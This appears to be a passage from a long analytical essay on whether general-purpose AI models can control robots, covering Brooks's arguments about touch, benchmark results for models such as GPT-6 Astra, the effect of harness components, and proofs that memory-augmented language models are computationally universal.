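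Brooks drew advice on how to build AI from a similar view of evolution. Other researchers built separate units for seeing, planning and acting, which passed internal descriptions of the world to one another. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, instead divided a robot into independent layers, each connecting perception directly to action. One layer might avoid walls while another explored. The robot used "the world as its own model", looking again instead of consulting a stored map. Brooks recounts in *Peer Review* that an earlier version of this design led directly to the Roomba vacuum cleaner.

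The Roomba has a useful physical skill without anything resembling thought, but its approach is harder to extend to the rest of human work. One objection, in University at Buffalo notes on the 1991 paper, is that memory, reasoning and taking advice all require concepts, and therefore representations. A robot told about a guest's allergy, for example, can't check the allergy by looking at the room again. Another reply, *Intelligence without Robots*, argued that a robot is neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research, and that researchers could study complete agents in operating systems and databases instead.

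Abilities have since arrived in an order that favours the critics. In a later essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks (2025) acknowledges that language models became fluent from language alone, without the grounding that everyone had expected them to need. He says the methods behind such successes surprised most researchers, including him.

The evolutionary explanation of the paradox also fits recent history poorly. If older abilities were always harder for machines, seeing should have been harder than talking, because eyes are far older than language. But neural networks have dominated image labelling since 2012, years before any program could hold a fluent conversation. The amount of recorded data seems to better predict the order in which machines gained abilities. People had stored vast numbers of photographs and sentences, but hardly anyone had recorded what hands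 feel.

Moravec's explanation suits the period when programmers had to write the rules themselves. A mathematician can write down the rules of calculus, but nobody can write down everything the fingers do when tying a shoelace. Networks that learn from data need examples instead of written rules. Some of the difficulty probably also comes from the tasks themselves, because a physical mistake, such as dropping a glass, is harder to undo than a badly chosen word in a text.

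### What hands can feel

In a 2025 essay, Brooks accepts that data matters but argues that companies building humanoid robots are collecting the wrong kind. He says learning from examples succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers had already worked out how to record each one and which parts of the signal to keep. Telephone companies, for example, had learned how far they could compress a voice before listeners stopped understanding it. If people could follow the compressed speech, it still contained the information a learning program would need. There is no comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back to someone else.

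He then shows how much people rely on touch. In a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, she fumbles repeatedly, drops a match and takes four times as long. A hand has about 17,000 touch receptors of the kind Johansson studied, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Other sensors in the muscles and tendons detect stretch and force.

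Brooks also quotes his colleague Benjie Holson on how robots usually learn. A person steers the robot by remote control through the same short activity hundreds of times, and a network learns to copy the movements. The person usually can't feel forces at the robot's wrists or anything it touches, and can do little with the robot's fingers except open and close them. Holson guesses from videos that this method is precise to within one to three centimetres. That is good enough for folding towels, which may be one reason so many demonstrations involve laundry. Holson's harder challenges for robots include hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out and cleaning peanut butter off their own hands.

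Brooks's point about recording touch data is more convincing than his point about specially designed processing. He says that image recognition depended on convolution, a network structure inspired by the visual system of cats and monkeys. But newer image networks can do without it, given enough training data. Even if touch data needs no special structure, somebody still has to collect it.

Brooks has a commercial interest in the question, because his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why it doesn't make humanoids. Companies that do make humanoids have at least as much at stake on the other side.

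### Training from video, simulation and gloves

Figure, one of those companies, argues that a humanoid can learn from ordinary video of people because it views the world from a similar height and has similar joints. According to a press report that Brooks quotes, Tesla has workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold T-shirts and pick things up. Both companies' approaches could work even if video doesn't capture everything hands feel, as long as the missing information matters little for most tasks or the robot can work it out from what it sees. For example, a cook can tell roughly how hard somebody is gripping a tomato from the dent in it.

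Physical Intelligence's robot-trained model, π0.7, offers some support for the idea that video alone is enough to understand the physical world, because it can peel vegetables using camera images and joint positions. Joint positions also give an indirect sense of touch, because a gripper that stops before it has fully closed is probably holding something. However, π0.7 learned mainly from recordings that include the robots' commands, which video of people lacks, so the result doesn't show that video alone is enough.

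Simulation is another source of force data. A physics simulator has to calculate how hard objects press on each other, so it can give a virtual fingertip a reading for every moment of a task. The robot can also practise millions of times without breaking anything. But simulated cloth or peanut butter may not behave like the real thing, so what a robot learns in simulation may not transfer to the real world. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives particular attention to this problem.

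Brooks describes a wearable device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT that fixes a robot hand about ten centimetres from the wearer's own. The robot's fingers copy the movements of the wearer's fingers, and sensors on the robot hand record what it touches. The wearer feels resistance at the finger joints but no sensation on the skin. Brooks considers this an improvement on video, though far from capturing everything a person feels. He therefore objects to particular data and sensors rather than to the idea that a machine could learn dexterity from recordings.

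### Missing knowledge or missing sensors

A robot that fails to light a match may lack the knowledge to do it or the sense of touch it requires. One way to find out which is to have a person control the robot. If someone who sees and feels only what the robot's sensors provide can light the match with the robot's hand, then the sensors are good enough and the model lacks knowledge. Brooks applies the same reasoning to telephone speech. In his 2018 essay, he noted that a person using a cheap plastic reach-grabber, with two fingers and no touch at the tips, was more dexterous than any robot hand yet built. That suggests robots then lacked a good deal of knowledge, although a person holding a grabber can still feel its weight and resistance through the handle.

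Physical Intelligence's shirt-folding comparison comes close to this test. π0.7 succeeded about as often as people operating the same arms remotely, so on that task the arms, sensors and remote controls probably explain more of the gap between the robot and a person folding by hand than anything the model hasn't learned. With practice on the arms, though, the operators might have done better than π0.7. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for matches, buttons or peanut butter, where touch should matter more.

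Another test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, giving one extra video and the other touch-sensor readings. If only the touch readings helped with matches, Brooks would be right about what is missing. If enough extra video helped just as much, the problem would have been too little data rather than the wrong kind.

Neither test shows whether touch matters for doing a task or only for learning it. The woman with numb fingertips eventually lit the match, but she had spent her whole life handling small objects with full sensation. To find out, researchers could train a robot with touch sensors and then switch the sensors off. If it could no longer light matches, every robot doing such work would need the sensors. Otherwise, a few robots with sensors might learn the skill and pass it on to cheaper robots without them.

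## General-purpose models that control robots

As late as July 2026, general-purpose models that could explain how to put a plate on a stove nearly always failed when they had to move a robot's arm to do it. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic gave a range of language models direct control of a simulated arm in a kitchen. After each movement, the model received new pictures and readings from the gripper's force sensors, then chose the next movement. Success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5 per cent across models. Newer models generally got further than older ones before failing. No model ever got a simulated humanoid robot to stand up from the floor. In June, Anthropic had also reported that its latest Claude models could not move a beach ball precisely with a real robot dog.

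Part of the difficulty in controlling the arm was probably working out where objects were. In *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic's agent for writing software succeeded in 84.9 per cent of attempts on LIBERO, the collection of tasks from which Berman and colleagues adapted theirs. But it had access to the simulator's internal state, which a robot in a real kitchen would not have. The two experiments also differ in other ways, so difficulty locating objects can't explain the whole gap between 5.5 and 84.9 per cent.

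OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and several research groups connected it to robots within weeks. Zhang and colleagues compared the model with all 40 robot-trained policies on a public leaderboard. Under their two rules for direct control, a model cannot use a learned robot policy or be fine-tuned.

### One turn of the control loop

The leaderboard belongs to RoboDojo, a simulated test with 42 tabletop tasks for a robot with two arms. In one of the simpler tasks, the robot has to find a named object, such as a pair of scissors, among several others and lift it at least 10 centimetres. A single turn goes like this:

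1. The model receives three colour pictures, one from a camera on the robot's head and one from each wrist. It also receives 14 numbers for the position, tilt and opening of the two grippers, the angles of the arm joints, and the number of time steps left. It gets no measurement of depth, so it has to judge from the pictures how far away the scissors are.
2. The model must answer with one of two commands. One of them gives up. The other names a target for either gripper or both, with positions in metres and angles in degrees, and comes with a short note on what the model has observed and why it is moving.
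3. Software with no learned parts checks the target, works out which joint angles would bring the gripper there, and plans a path. If the gripper can't reach the target, the software returns an error and the arm stays still.
4. The arm follows the path. If the model has asked for the gripper to open or close, that happens afterwards.
5. The model receives new pictures and a report of how far the gripper ended up from its target, perhaps 20 millimetres, and the next turn begins.

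The model has at most 100 turns. The harness keeps all the text from earlier turns but only the two latest sets of pictures, so the model's notes are the main record of what earlier pictures showed.

The reports of what actually happened let the model correct mistakes. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues reversed the sign of every coordinate without telling the model, although the permitted range of targets gave a hint. In one attempt, Astra sent the gripper the wrong way. When the wrist camera showed the near edge of the table, Astra wrote that it had confused forward and back, and it lifted the scissors on its nineteenth turn. Astra had solved all eight layouts without interference. It succeeded in four of eight attempts with reversed coordinates, and in three of eight when the software shifted every movement by an average of 10 centimetres in a random direction. Eight attempts are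 too few to show which change is harder.

### First place with a 22 per cent success rate

Astra completed 472 of its 2,100 attempts, an average success rate of 22.48 per cent. The best robot-trained policy, DM0.5, averaged 19.34 per cent. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, averaged 0.88 per cent with the same instructions and path-planning software, and DeepSeek-Flash averaged 1.92 per cent in fewer attempts. Most of the difference between Astra, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-Flash must come from the models themselves, because all three would have done about equally well if success had depended mainly on the software.

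RoboDojo sorts its tasks into five categories, and Astra's results vary widely between them.

| Category | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | Best policy in that category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% | 17.0% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 20.4% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% | 32.3% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 47.4% |
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% | 4.4% |

Astra ranks first only because of the category in the last row. Across the other four categories, DM0.5 averages 23.7 per cent and Astra 20.4 per cent.

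The split is even clearer in single tasks. In one, the robot has to complete an equation by choosing the right symbol and putting it in place. Astra succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts, and none of the 40 policies ever did. In another, the robot has to answer an opponent's Mahjong move with the matching tile from its own collection. The best policy succeeded in 90 per cent of attempts and Astra in none, although Zhang and colleagues describe an attempt in which Astra selected the correct tile. Astra built a block tower in 2 per cent of attempts, against 78.7 per cent for the best policy. In one failure, it knocked over its tower while reaching for the next block.

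The ranking compares Astra and the policies under different conditions. Astra had a written description of each task, and nobody re-ran the policies with the same text. The policies had the advantage of training on robot data, in some cases for these same tasks. Zhang and colleagues also ran Astra through the test only once, with one harness, and changes to the harness can raise its score.

OpenAI may also have trained Astra on robot data. It has not released Astra's weights, and Zhang and colleagues say the possibility that Astra's training data included material about this test is "unquantified rather than ruled out". Berman and colleagues, by contrast, describe their result as what a chat model with no robotics training can do. Results alone can't show how much of the improvement since July comes from better general reasoning and how much from robot data.

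The reason for Astra's success matters less for the claim that one system could do most tasks, because the same weights control the robot and do the bookkeeping either way. It matters more for predicting how Astra would handle a chore that nobody has recorded. If Astra succeeds because it was trained on recordings of many robots, it may fail at chores those recordings don't cover.

### The same split on other tests

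*Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four general-purpose models on a benchmark called RoboColiseum. The models received only the benchmark's original instructions, so the objection about written descriptions doesn't apply. Two robot-trained policies led the combined leaderboard with 77.5 and 76.9 points out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 76.3 and Astra with 76.0. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 70.9 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 66.9, though Argon ran with less reasoning than the others because it responded too slowly. So Astra is not the only general-purpose model that can control a gripper, and OpenAI is not the only company with one that can.

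The combined score is an average of four tracks. Astra scored 99.4 on the instruction-following track, where instructions name an object such as the blue billiard ball or the larger block. On general manipulation, which includes pouring, scooping and inserting, Opus 5.5 scored 46.7 and Astra 45.9. The four robot-trained policies that Huang and colleagues list scored between 63.2 and 66.1. These scores give credit for completed steps, so the models probably finished a smaller share of the tasks than the scores suggest.

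All four general-purpose models scored zero at stacking bowls, mainly because they repeatedly failed to grip the rim and ran out of steps. Astra had outscored the four leading policies at this task in RoboDojo, so success in one simulator is evidently a poor guide to success at the same task in another. Poor camera images also affected some models more than others. Noise, missing frames and a partly covered lens lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's score for following instructions by 77 points, from 95.5, but lowered Opus 5.5's by only about 20.

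*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026), by a robot company's research group, compared Astra controlling robots directly with a hybrid of Astra and π0.5, a robot-trained model from the company that later built π0.7. In the hybrid, π0.5 proposed a series of movements, and Astra either accepted the first few or replaced them with its own. On ten RoboDojo tasks, Astra succeeded in 26 per cent of attempts alone and 48 per cent with π0.5. Published results for π0.5 alone work out at about 16 per cent on the same mixture of tasks, most of which the Galbot Team had chosen because π0.5 did badly on them. In the hybrid, 86 per cent of steps followed π0.5's proposals.

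Adding π0.5 did not help Astra on ten tasks from another benchmark, RoboLab. These tasks mostly involve picking up objects with one arm and placing them elsewhere, and RoboLab supplies no training data for them. Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts alone and 46 of 50 with π0.5, while π0.5 alone succeeded in 18. This is one of the fairer comparisons available, because neither Astra nor π0.5 had been prepared for these particular tasks. It suggests that adding a learned policy helps when the movement itself is difficult, but hinders when the difficult part is understanding the request.

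Berman and colleagues had found in July that a model supervising a robot policy generally did worse than the policy alone, except on tasks the policy couldn't do. With Astra, supervision improved the average result on both of the Galbot Team's benchmarks.

General-purpose models can also do well at tasks that require memory. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026), Astra completed 737 of 800 attempts (92.1 per cent) at tasks such as counting and repeating a pattern. The best leaderboard entry, a policy trained on demonstrations of these tasks, scored 60.8 per cent. People scored 90.5 per cent, but they used a different interface that made commands easier to give, so the result doesn't show that Astra is better than people at these tasks.

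Zhou and colleagues ran Astra on five further sets of tasks, including their own version of the RoboDojo test, where it succeeded in 26.9 per cent of attempts. Astra had received demonstrations as video frames, written steps and recorded movements, although they sometimes call these results zero-shot. The table shows their results for two other benchmarks alongside the results above.

| Test | What it mostly involves | General-purpose model | Robot-trained policy |
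|---|---|---|---|
| RoboLab (ten tasks) | Picking and placing with one arm | Astra, 98% | π0.5, 36% |
| RoboMME | Remembering what happened earlier | Astra, 92% | Best entry, 61% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | Two arms working together | Astra with demonstrations, 76% | OpenWAM-α, 67% |
| RoboDojo | Mixed tabletop tasks | Astra, 22% | DM0.5, 19% |
| RoboColiseum (manipulation) | Grasping, pouring, inserting | Opus 5.5, 47 points | Paimon, 66 points |
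| RoboCasa GR1 | Household tasks with humanoid hands | Astra with demonstrations, 19% | OpenWAM-α, 61% |

Compared with robot-trained models, general-purpose models do best on tasks where a simple gripper is enough and the hard part is deciding what to move. They do worst on tasks that require robotic fingers. All six tests are simulations, and the percentages depend as much on the difficulty of each test as on the models. RoboDojo, for example, seems to be hard for all the models.

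### Tasks that need exact geometry

Zhou and colleagues built a test from familiar objects to find out what goes wrong when the instructions are easy but the movement is hard. It has 36 scenes in nine families. In one, the robot has to turn a long bar to fit through a narrow opening and keep it at the correct angle as it passes through. In others, it stands a book upright in a slot or puts a mug away with the handle pointing in a given direction. Astra succeeded in 4 of the 36 scenes (11.1 per cent) and failed completely in seven of the nine families. With a demonstration, it succeeded in half the scenes.

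A recurring fault is that one movement makes the next impossible. On a different benchmark, Astra had to open a drawer and put a bowl inside. It opened the drawer, which then blocked the arm's path to the bowl. A person would probably move the bowl first or reach around the drawer.

The same fault turned up on a real robot with two arms, on which Zhou and colleagues tried five tasks, five times each.

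| Task | No demonstration | One demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Put a block in a bowl | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Pick up a mango next to a peach | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Fit a block into a tight cup | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Pour a cup's contents into a drawer | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Swap the fruit and vegetables on a shelf | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All tasks | 10 of 25 | 20 of 25 |

The mango was too long for the gripper to grasp lengthwise, so the robot had to turn its hand and grasp the fruit across the middle, and the peach blocked the way straight down. Astra sometimes failed to turn the hand and sometimes ran the arm into the peach. With the tight cup, it once picked up the block correctly but twisted the wrist so far inwards that the joint couldn't make the turn needed to insert it. The overall rate of 40 per cent is imprecise because it comes from only 25 attempts, and other tasks would have given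 a different rate. The difference between the first row and the others is more informative.

One demonstration doubled the number of successes here, but in experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a demonstration made Astra less successful. On 340 matched RoboDojo attempts, its success rate fell from 22.9 per cent to 17.9 when it received pictures with gripper positions, and to 12.9 when it received a written account. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Astra may have copied positions from an example in which the objects were in different places. Zhou and colleagues also found that success depended on the kind of demonstration. On five simulated tasks, pictures of only the beginning and the end lowered success from 64 per cent to 46, while video, written steps and recorded movements together raised it to 86. Their examples may have been easier to follow because many of the changes between scenes,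 such as new lighting, did not move the objects.

### Missing senses and clumsy fingers

Astra's failures could come from a lack of knowledge or a lack of sensory information. Zhou and colleagues tested how much extra sensory information helped on four difficult tasks. With ordinary pictures, Astra succeeded in 47.5 per cent of attempts. Information about the cameras' positions and lenses raised this to 60 per cent, and an exact map of the distance to every visible surface raised it to 67.5 per cent.

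Touch made a greater difference. On five tasks that depend on contact, such as inserting an HDMI plug, Astra succeeded in 14 per cent of attempts with pictures alone. Adding raw images from touch sensors in the gripper raised that to 30 per cent, and giving the same forces as numbers raised it to 50 per cent. In one attempt, the numbers showed the plug pressing against something, and Astra backed off and corrected the angle before pushing again. This is a little evidence for Brooks's view that robots need touch, though Astra made better use of touch as text than as images. Half the attempts still failed even with the numbers, so missing senses can't be the only reason for the failures.

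The commands available to the model may explain another part. In the RoboDojo tests, Astra could only specify where the gripper should go. Zhang and colleagues point out that a task needing continuous contact, such as wiping, might be impossible to express with such commands, even for a model that understood the task perfectly. Wiping is only an illustration, but a similar limitation may have affected the Mahjong and tube-insertion tasks.

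Robot hands with fingers give a model many more things to control. The Galbot Team had Astra control such hands directly on ten simulated tasks, and it scored 16.6 out of 100. A version of π0.5 trained on 100 demonstrations of each task scored 44.2, and the two together scored 61.6. Astra sometimes closed all the fingers at once and pushed the object away. In one case it reported that an egg was upright when it was lying on its side.

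*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* tested whether Astra could write a program to make a real robot hand grasp a toy. Its first program failed, as did the versions it wrote after summarising its own failures and after getting a hint from a person. When people wrote the grasping script, the robot picked up the toy every time, so the hand was capable of the task, but Astra didn't know how to use it.

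Practice can supply some of that knowledge. Zhang and colleagues had Astra write a program for two simulated hands at a piano, and let it revise the program after learning which keys had sounded. After 33 attempts, the hands played "Twinkle, Twinkle" with an F1 score of 0.90. F1 is lowered by both wrong and missing notes, and a perfect performance scores 1. A controller that had learned the piece by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, scored 0.89. A passage from a Chopin nocturne reached only 0.60 after 150 attempts. The finished "Twinkle" program also scored 0.90 on a C major scale it had not been tried on before. It scored only 0.56 on a D major scale, which needs black keys, so its skill carried over less from one scale to the next than a pianist's does.

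### Delay and moving objects

General-purpose models are slow at controlling robots. Zhou and colleagues report that Astra took an average of 28 minutes per RoboDojo attempt, more than ten times as long as the robot-trained policies they timed. Attempts on the real robot could take about 20 minutes. In the Galbot Team's ten RoboDojo tasks, direct control used 1.13 billion tokens over 50 attempts, or about 23 million per attempt.

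Whether this counts against the claim depends on how quickly the task must be done. A block on a table will still be there after 20 minutes, but a robot that is losing its balance must respond immediately. Berman and colleagues estimated that a model would have to issue about 83 commands a second to keep a legged robot upright in real time, whereas models that skip their reasoning issued one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is at least 200 times too slow.

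Researchers usually work around the delay by pausing the simulation while the model computes. The Galbot Team did this when Astra guided a humanoid robot over an obstacle course. Thirty seconds of walking required 250 requests to the model, which averaged 40 seconds each, or about 2.8 hours in total. Astra planned the movements and a separate trained controller carried them out, but none of the five attempts reached the end of the course. Because the simulation was paused during each request, the model's slowness did not cause these failures.

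Moving objects cause trouble for a related reason. In a RoboDojo task where the robot has to pick an object off a conveyor belt to match a picture, Astra scored 4 out of 100. The belt keeps moving during each arm movement, but the model looks only between movements, so it can't correct the arm's target partway through, the way a person adjusts their hand while catching a ball. The belt probably doesn't move while the model computes, because the simulated clock seems to advance only while the arm moves. The four leading robot-trained policies all scored 0 on this task, so the difficulty isn't specific to language models.

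Navigating a building is easier, because the walls do not move. The Galbot Team had Astra follow written directions through simulated buildings, and it reached the goal in 92 per cent of attempts. When it had to search a building for an object, it succeeded in 82 per cent of attempts but took long detours.

### Broken equipment

Zhang and colleagues also tried Astra on real robot arms but had to stop because it repeatedly gave unreasonable or unsafe commands. Some damaged the equipment, though nobody was hurt. The 33 attempts they kept include one complete success, at stacking bowls. They warn that these attempts are a selected sample and can't be used to estimate how reliable Astra is.

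While controlling the robot that Zhou and colleagues used, Astra knocked over the shelf it was supposed to rearrange. The control software had checked that the joints could make each movement, but not whether the arm would hit anything on the way. A robot-trained policy can also hit things, but direct control is riskier because the commands may suit the target object without accounting for everything around it, as when Astra toppled the tower and the vase in simulation.

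Harmful mistakes bear on ability as well as safety. A robot that empties the dishwasher but breaks a shelf hasn't done the task as well as a typical human would. A success rate based only on where the plates end up would leave out the broken shelf, or a hand on a hot stove. For jobs such as lifting an old man out of bed, the rate of harmful mistakes probably matters more than the success rate.

### Operating a robot like a computer program

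These weaknesses may call for a separate kind of model, or only for more training of the same kind. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, expect one general model to take over. They start from agents that operate ordinary software by looking at screenshots and using a mouse and keyboard. If a program shows what a robot sees and has buttons for moving it, such an agent can control the robot without any change to the agent's design.

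An agent using Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash was tested in four competitions held in connection with the 2026 European Conference on Computer Vision. Only the software changed between competitions. The agent came first at marking the useful part of an object, such as a drawer handle, in a 3D scan of a room, and second at marking the objects in a video that fit a description of their movement. It came third at finding a place by asking a guide for directions, and sixth at following written directions through a building.

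These results are good evidence that one agent can look around, find its way and point accurately, but weak evidence about physical work, because none of the four competitions involved handling an object. In the two marking contests, first place also depended on other trained models inside the software, which drew the outlines while the agent decided where to click and which outlines to keep. One of those models had been specially trained on the collection of scenes from which the contest took its tasks.

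A smaller experiment in the same paper is more relevant to robots. Aggarwal and Welleck trained Qwen3.5, an ordinary vision-language model with 9 billion weights, and π0.5 on the same 1,000 demonstrations of two gift-box tasks with a pair of simulated arms. π0.5 has an action head, the same kind of part as π0.7's action expert, whereas Qwen3.5 wrote each movement as text. Over 1,000 new attempts, Qwen3.5 succeeded in 56 per cent and π0.5 in 59 per cent. Qwen3.5 needed about 400 milliseconds for each action, so writing movements as text need not cause the long delays seen with Astra.

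From this, and from the history of computer use, they predict that robotics will converge on "a single model that writes code, solves mathematics problems, operates computers, and controls robots". Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Two years ago, general models couldn't click accurately. Developers drew marks on the screen to help them, or added a separate trained model to find the right button.
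2. With more training, both aids became unnecessary, and one model now writes the coordinates of a click as text.
3. Most robot-trained models have an action head today because text seems too coarse for smooth movement, which is what people once thought about clicking.
4. The methods that improved clicking have counterparts in robotics. Simulators can produce labelled pictures of objects in known positions, they can let a model practise by trial and error, and developers can reward it for speed.
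5. So the action head will probably go the same way as the separate model for finding buttons.

The fourth step is the weakest because simulated objects behave differently from real ones. This gap is likely to be widest in tasks that depend on fingers and contact. Developers of computer-use agents never had to close such a gap, because a practice copy of a spreadsheet program behaves exactly like the one in the office. A wrong click can also usually be undone, so trial and error carries little risk outside the simulator too. Aggarwal and Welleck name timing as the main difference between using a computer and controlling a robot, since a screen often stays the same until the agent acts, while the physical world keeps moving. They also accept that a humanoid robot has too many motors for a model to write every command as plain text, and that the model may need a more compact format or even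 an action head.

Lasting interference between handling objects and the model's other work would refute the prediction, but an action head wouldn't, because a network with a part for movement can still be one model. The gift-box experiment shows that an ordinary vision-language model can learn two physical tasks about as well as a robot-trained one. It doesn't show whether Qwen3.5 could still write code or keep accounts after it had learned to pack the box. A direct test of the prediction would have to measure both the physical tasks and the other work.

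## What components add, and when they do the work themselves

GPT-6 Astra needed cameras, software to plan the arm's path and a record of its earlier moves to lift a pair of scissors in RoboDojo. Those components couldn't have lifted the scissors without Astra, so the success doesn't show how much of the work Astra did. A forecast about one system with "the right components" means little unless it specifies what the components may do.

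### Five kinds of component

Components differ in what they supply, and this largely decides who deserves the credit when a task succeeds.

| Kind | What it supplies | Examples | Who gets the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Facts about the present situation | Cameras, touch sensors, depth measurements | The model |
| Persistence | What happened earlier | History, notes, saved summaries | The model, if it produced what the memory holds |
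| Computation | Exact results of stated operations | Calculators, running code | The model, unless the calculation is the whole task |
| Reach | Ways of acting | A mouse, a robot arm, a path planner | The model, if it chooses what to do and where |
| Skill | Decisions learned elsewhere | A robot-trained policy, a chess engine | The component, or both together |

The last column applies the rule for one system, which credits whatever made the decisions that mattered. A camera gets no credit because it makes no decisions. A path planner chooses how each joint turns, but this choice usually matters little because many paths would work. A chess engine gets the credit for a win because it chooses the winning moves.

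One toolkit can contain all five kinds. *ETA* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2026) describes 44 tools for robot agents. Some take pictures, save notes, run Python code or move an arm, and others are trained networks that propose ways to grasp an object. A reader who learns only that a model did a task "with tools" therefore can't tell how much of the task the model did.

Some components may also help the model or do the work for it, depending on what people put in them. A web search may return the solution itself, and a memory may contain an engineer's instructions for every step rather than the model's own notes.

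### A proof that memory is enough in principle

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. If it also always gives the same output for the same input, it is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Such a machine can't check that every bracket closes in a text of unlimited length. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) proved that adding an external memory removes this limit. An existing language model that can read from and write to such a memory can carry out any computation that a computer can.

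The proof uses a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape of cells that each hold a symbol, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a table of rules. A typical rule is "in state A, on reading 0, write 0, move right and go to state B". A universal Turing machine can imitate any other if its tape starts with a description of that machine. Schuurmans chose one with only 15 states and two symbols, and simulated it as follows:

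1. The memory holds the tape, the position of the head and a written prompt for each of the 15 states.
2. Simple software fetches the prompt for the current state and inserts the symbol under the head.
3. The model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM, works out which branch of an if-then instruction applies. It outputs the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state.
4. The software makes these changes in the memory, and the cycle repeats until the model outputs "halt".

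Fifteen states and two symbols give 30 combinations, but one state does the same thing for both symbols, so only 29 different prompts are needed. Schuurmans tried them all, and the model answered every one correctly. With randomness switched off, the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so the simulation stays exact however long it runs. The software only matches patterns and adds or subtracts whole numbers, which a finite automaton can also do, so the extra power doesn't come from the software being a full computer itself.

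The proof does not cover speed. Every step of the Turing machine requires a call to a model with 540 billion weights, and a useful program could take millions of steps.

It also doesn't show that a model would be reliable at ordinary work. Schuurmans described the model's behaviour as "brittle". Some other models failed, and Flan-U-PaLM couldn't reliably handle instructions of the form "if this, then that, otherwise something else". Even a small error rate would make a long computation likely to fail. A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would complete 10,000 steps without a mistake only about 37 per cent of the time (0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.37).

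The system doesn't learn, because its weights stay fixed and the program has to be on the tape from the start. Somebody would have to write an accounting program before the system could keep a hotel's accounts.

The language model also does very little here. A printed table with 29 rows could replace it, and the system would be just as universal. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini acknowledged a related weakness, that the surrounding software did some of the computation. They removed the separate memory and had the model read from the front of a long string of symbols and add new symbols at the end, so the string served as memory. With one fixed prompt, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly applied all 2,027 rules of a universal system of this kind. But something still has to store the string and move the model along it,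 and a longer printed table could still replace the model.

### The same model with a better harness

Components change how often a model succeeds. Wang and colleagues measured this by keeping Astra's weights fixed and changing the harness that Zhang and colleagues had used for RoboDojo. Repeating the full RoboDojo evaluation for every design would have taken too many resources, so they used 111 attempts covering all 42 tasks. The 23 tasks with the most variable results have four layouts each, and the other 19 have one. The original harness scored 29.7 on this set and 29.0 on the full evaluation, so the smaller set seems to be a fair substitute.

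| Harness | Kind of component added | Score | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | 29.7 | Not reported |
| Keeps every picture from the attempt | Persistence | 34.7 | $3.76 |
| Also stops each movement early | Reach | 38.0 | $4.94 |
| Also reports the actual grip | Information | 39.8 | $5.51 |
| Also estimates depth | Information | 42.4 | $7.74 |
| Also runs code, with no limit on decisions | Computation | 50.3 | $12.53 |

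The success rate rose from 22.5 per cent in the full evaluation of the original harness to 43.3 per cent with the final harness. The cost figures are based on 42 of the attempts and assume the lowest available price for text the model has already processed.

Keeping every picture let Astra refer back to an object the arm now hid. Wang and colleagues also moved the control loop into OpenAI's Codex software at this point, but the move did not help without the full history.

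Stopping movements early corrected a fault in the path planner, which occasionally swung the arm right across the table. Astra used to get a new picture only after such a movement had finished. Now each one stops after 20 control steps, about 0.8 seconds, so Astra can look again. Most of the gain was in precision tasks, where the score rose from 9.4 to 25.0, close to that of DM0.5. The harness therefore caused some of the apparent clumsiness in Astra's first RoboDojo results.

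The grip readings supplied simpler missing information. Without them, Astra received only the opening it had commanded after closing the gripper. In one attempt at inserting tubes, it commanded an opening of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the fingers stopped at 0.44 with force on both sides. The measured opening and the force show that the gripper was holding the tube.

Depth is harder to classify, because the estimates came from Depth Pro, a separate trained network that received only the same colour pictures as Astra. Its distances were off by tens of centimetres but mostly in the right order. In the 42 attempts that Wang and colleagues reviewed on video, the gripper closed on nothing 16 times, compared with 41 before. It seems fairer to count Depth Pro as a sensor than to credit it with a learned skill if a measurement can replace it without loss. Exact depth from the simulator, which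 involves no learned skill, gave a score of 46.0.

In the last step, Astra wrote short programs that traced a line from a point in a picture to the table top, which gave it coordinates to aim for. Its score on one layout of the tube task rose from 40 to 100. But Wang and colleagues also lifted the limit of 100 decisions in this step, so nobody can tell how much of the 7.9-point gain came from the code. They also ran each configuration only once on the 111 attempts. The 1.8-point gain with the grip readings could therefore be chance, but the total gain of 20.6 points almost certainly isn't.

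Astra still decided what to grasp, where to move and which calculations to do after each of these changes, so the final score measures Astra's own ability as much as the original score did.

### Additions that did not clearly help

Components that did more of the task for Astra mostly did not raise its score. Astra scored 34.6 with ready-made commands such as "pick", no higher than with plain target positions. With a trained network that proposed grasps, it scored at most 42.1, compared with 42.4 using estimated depth without the network.

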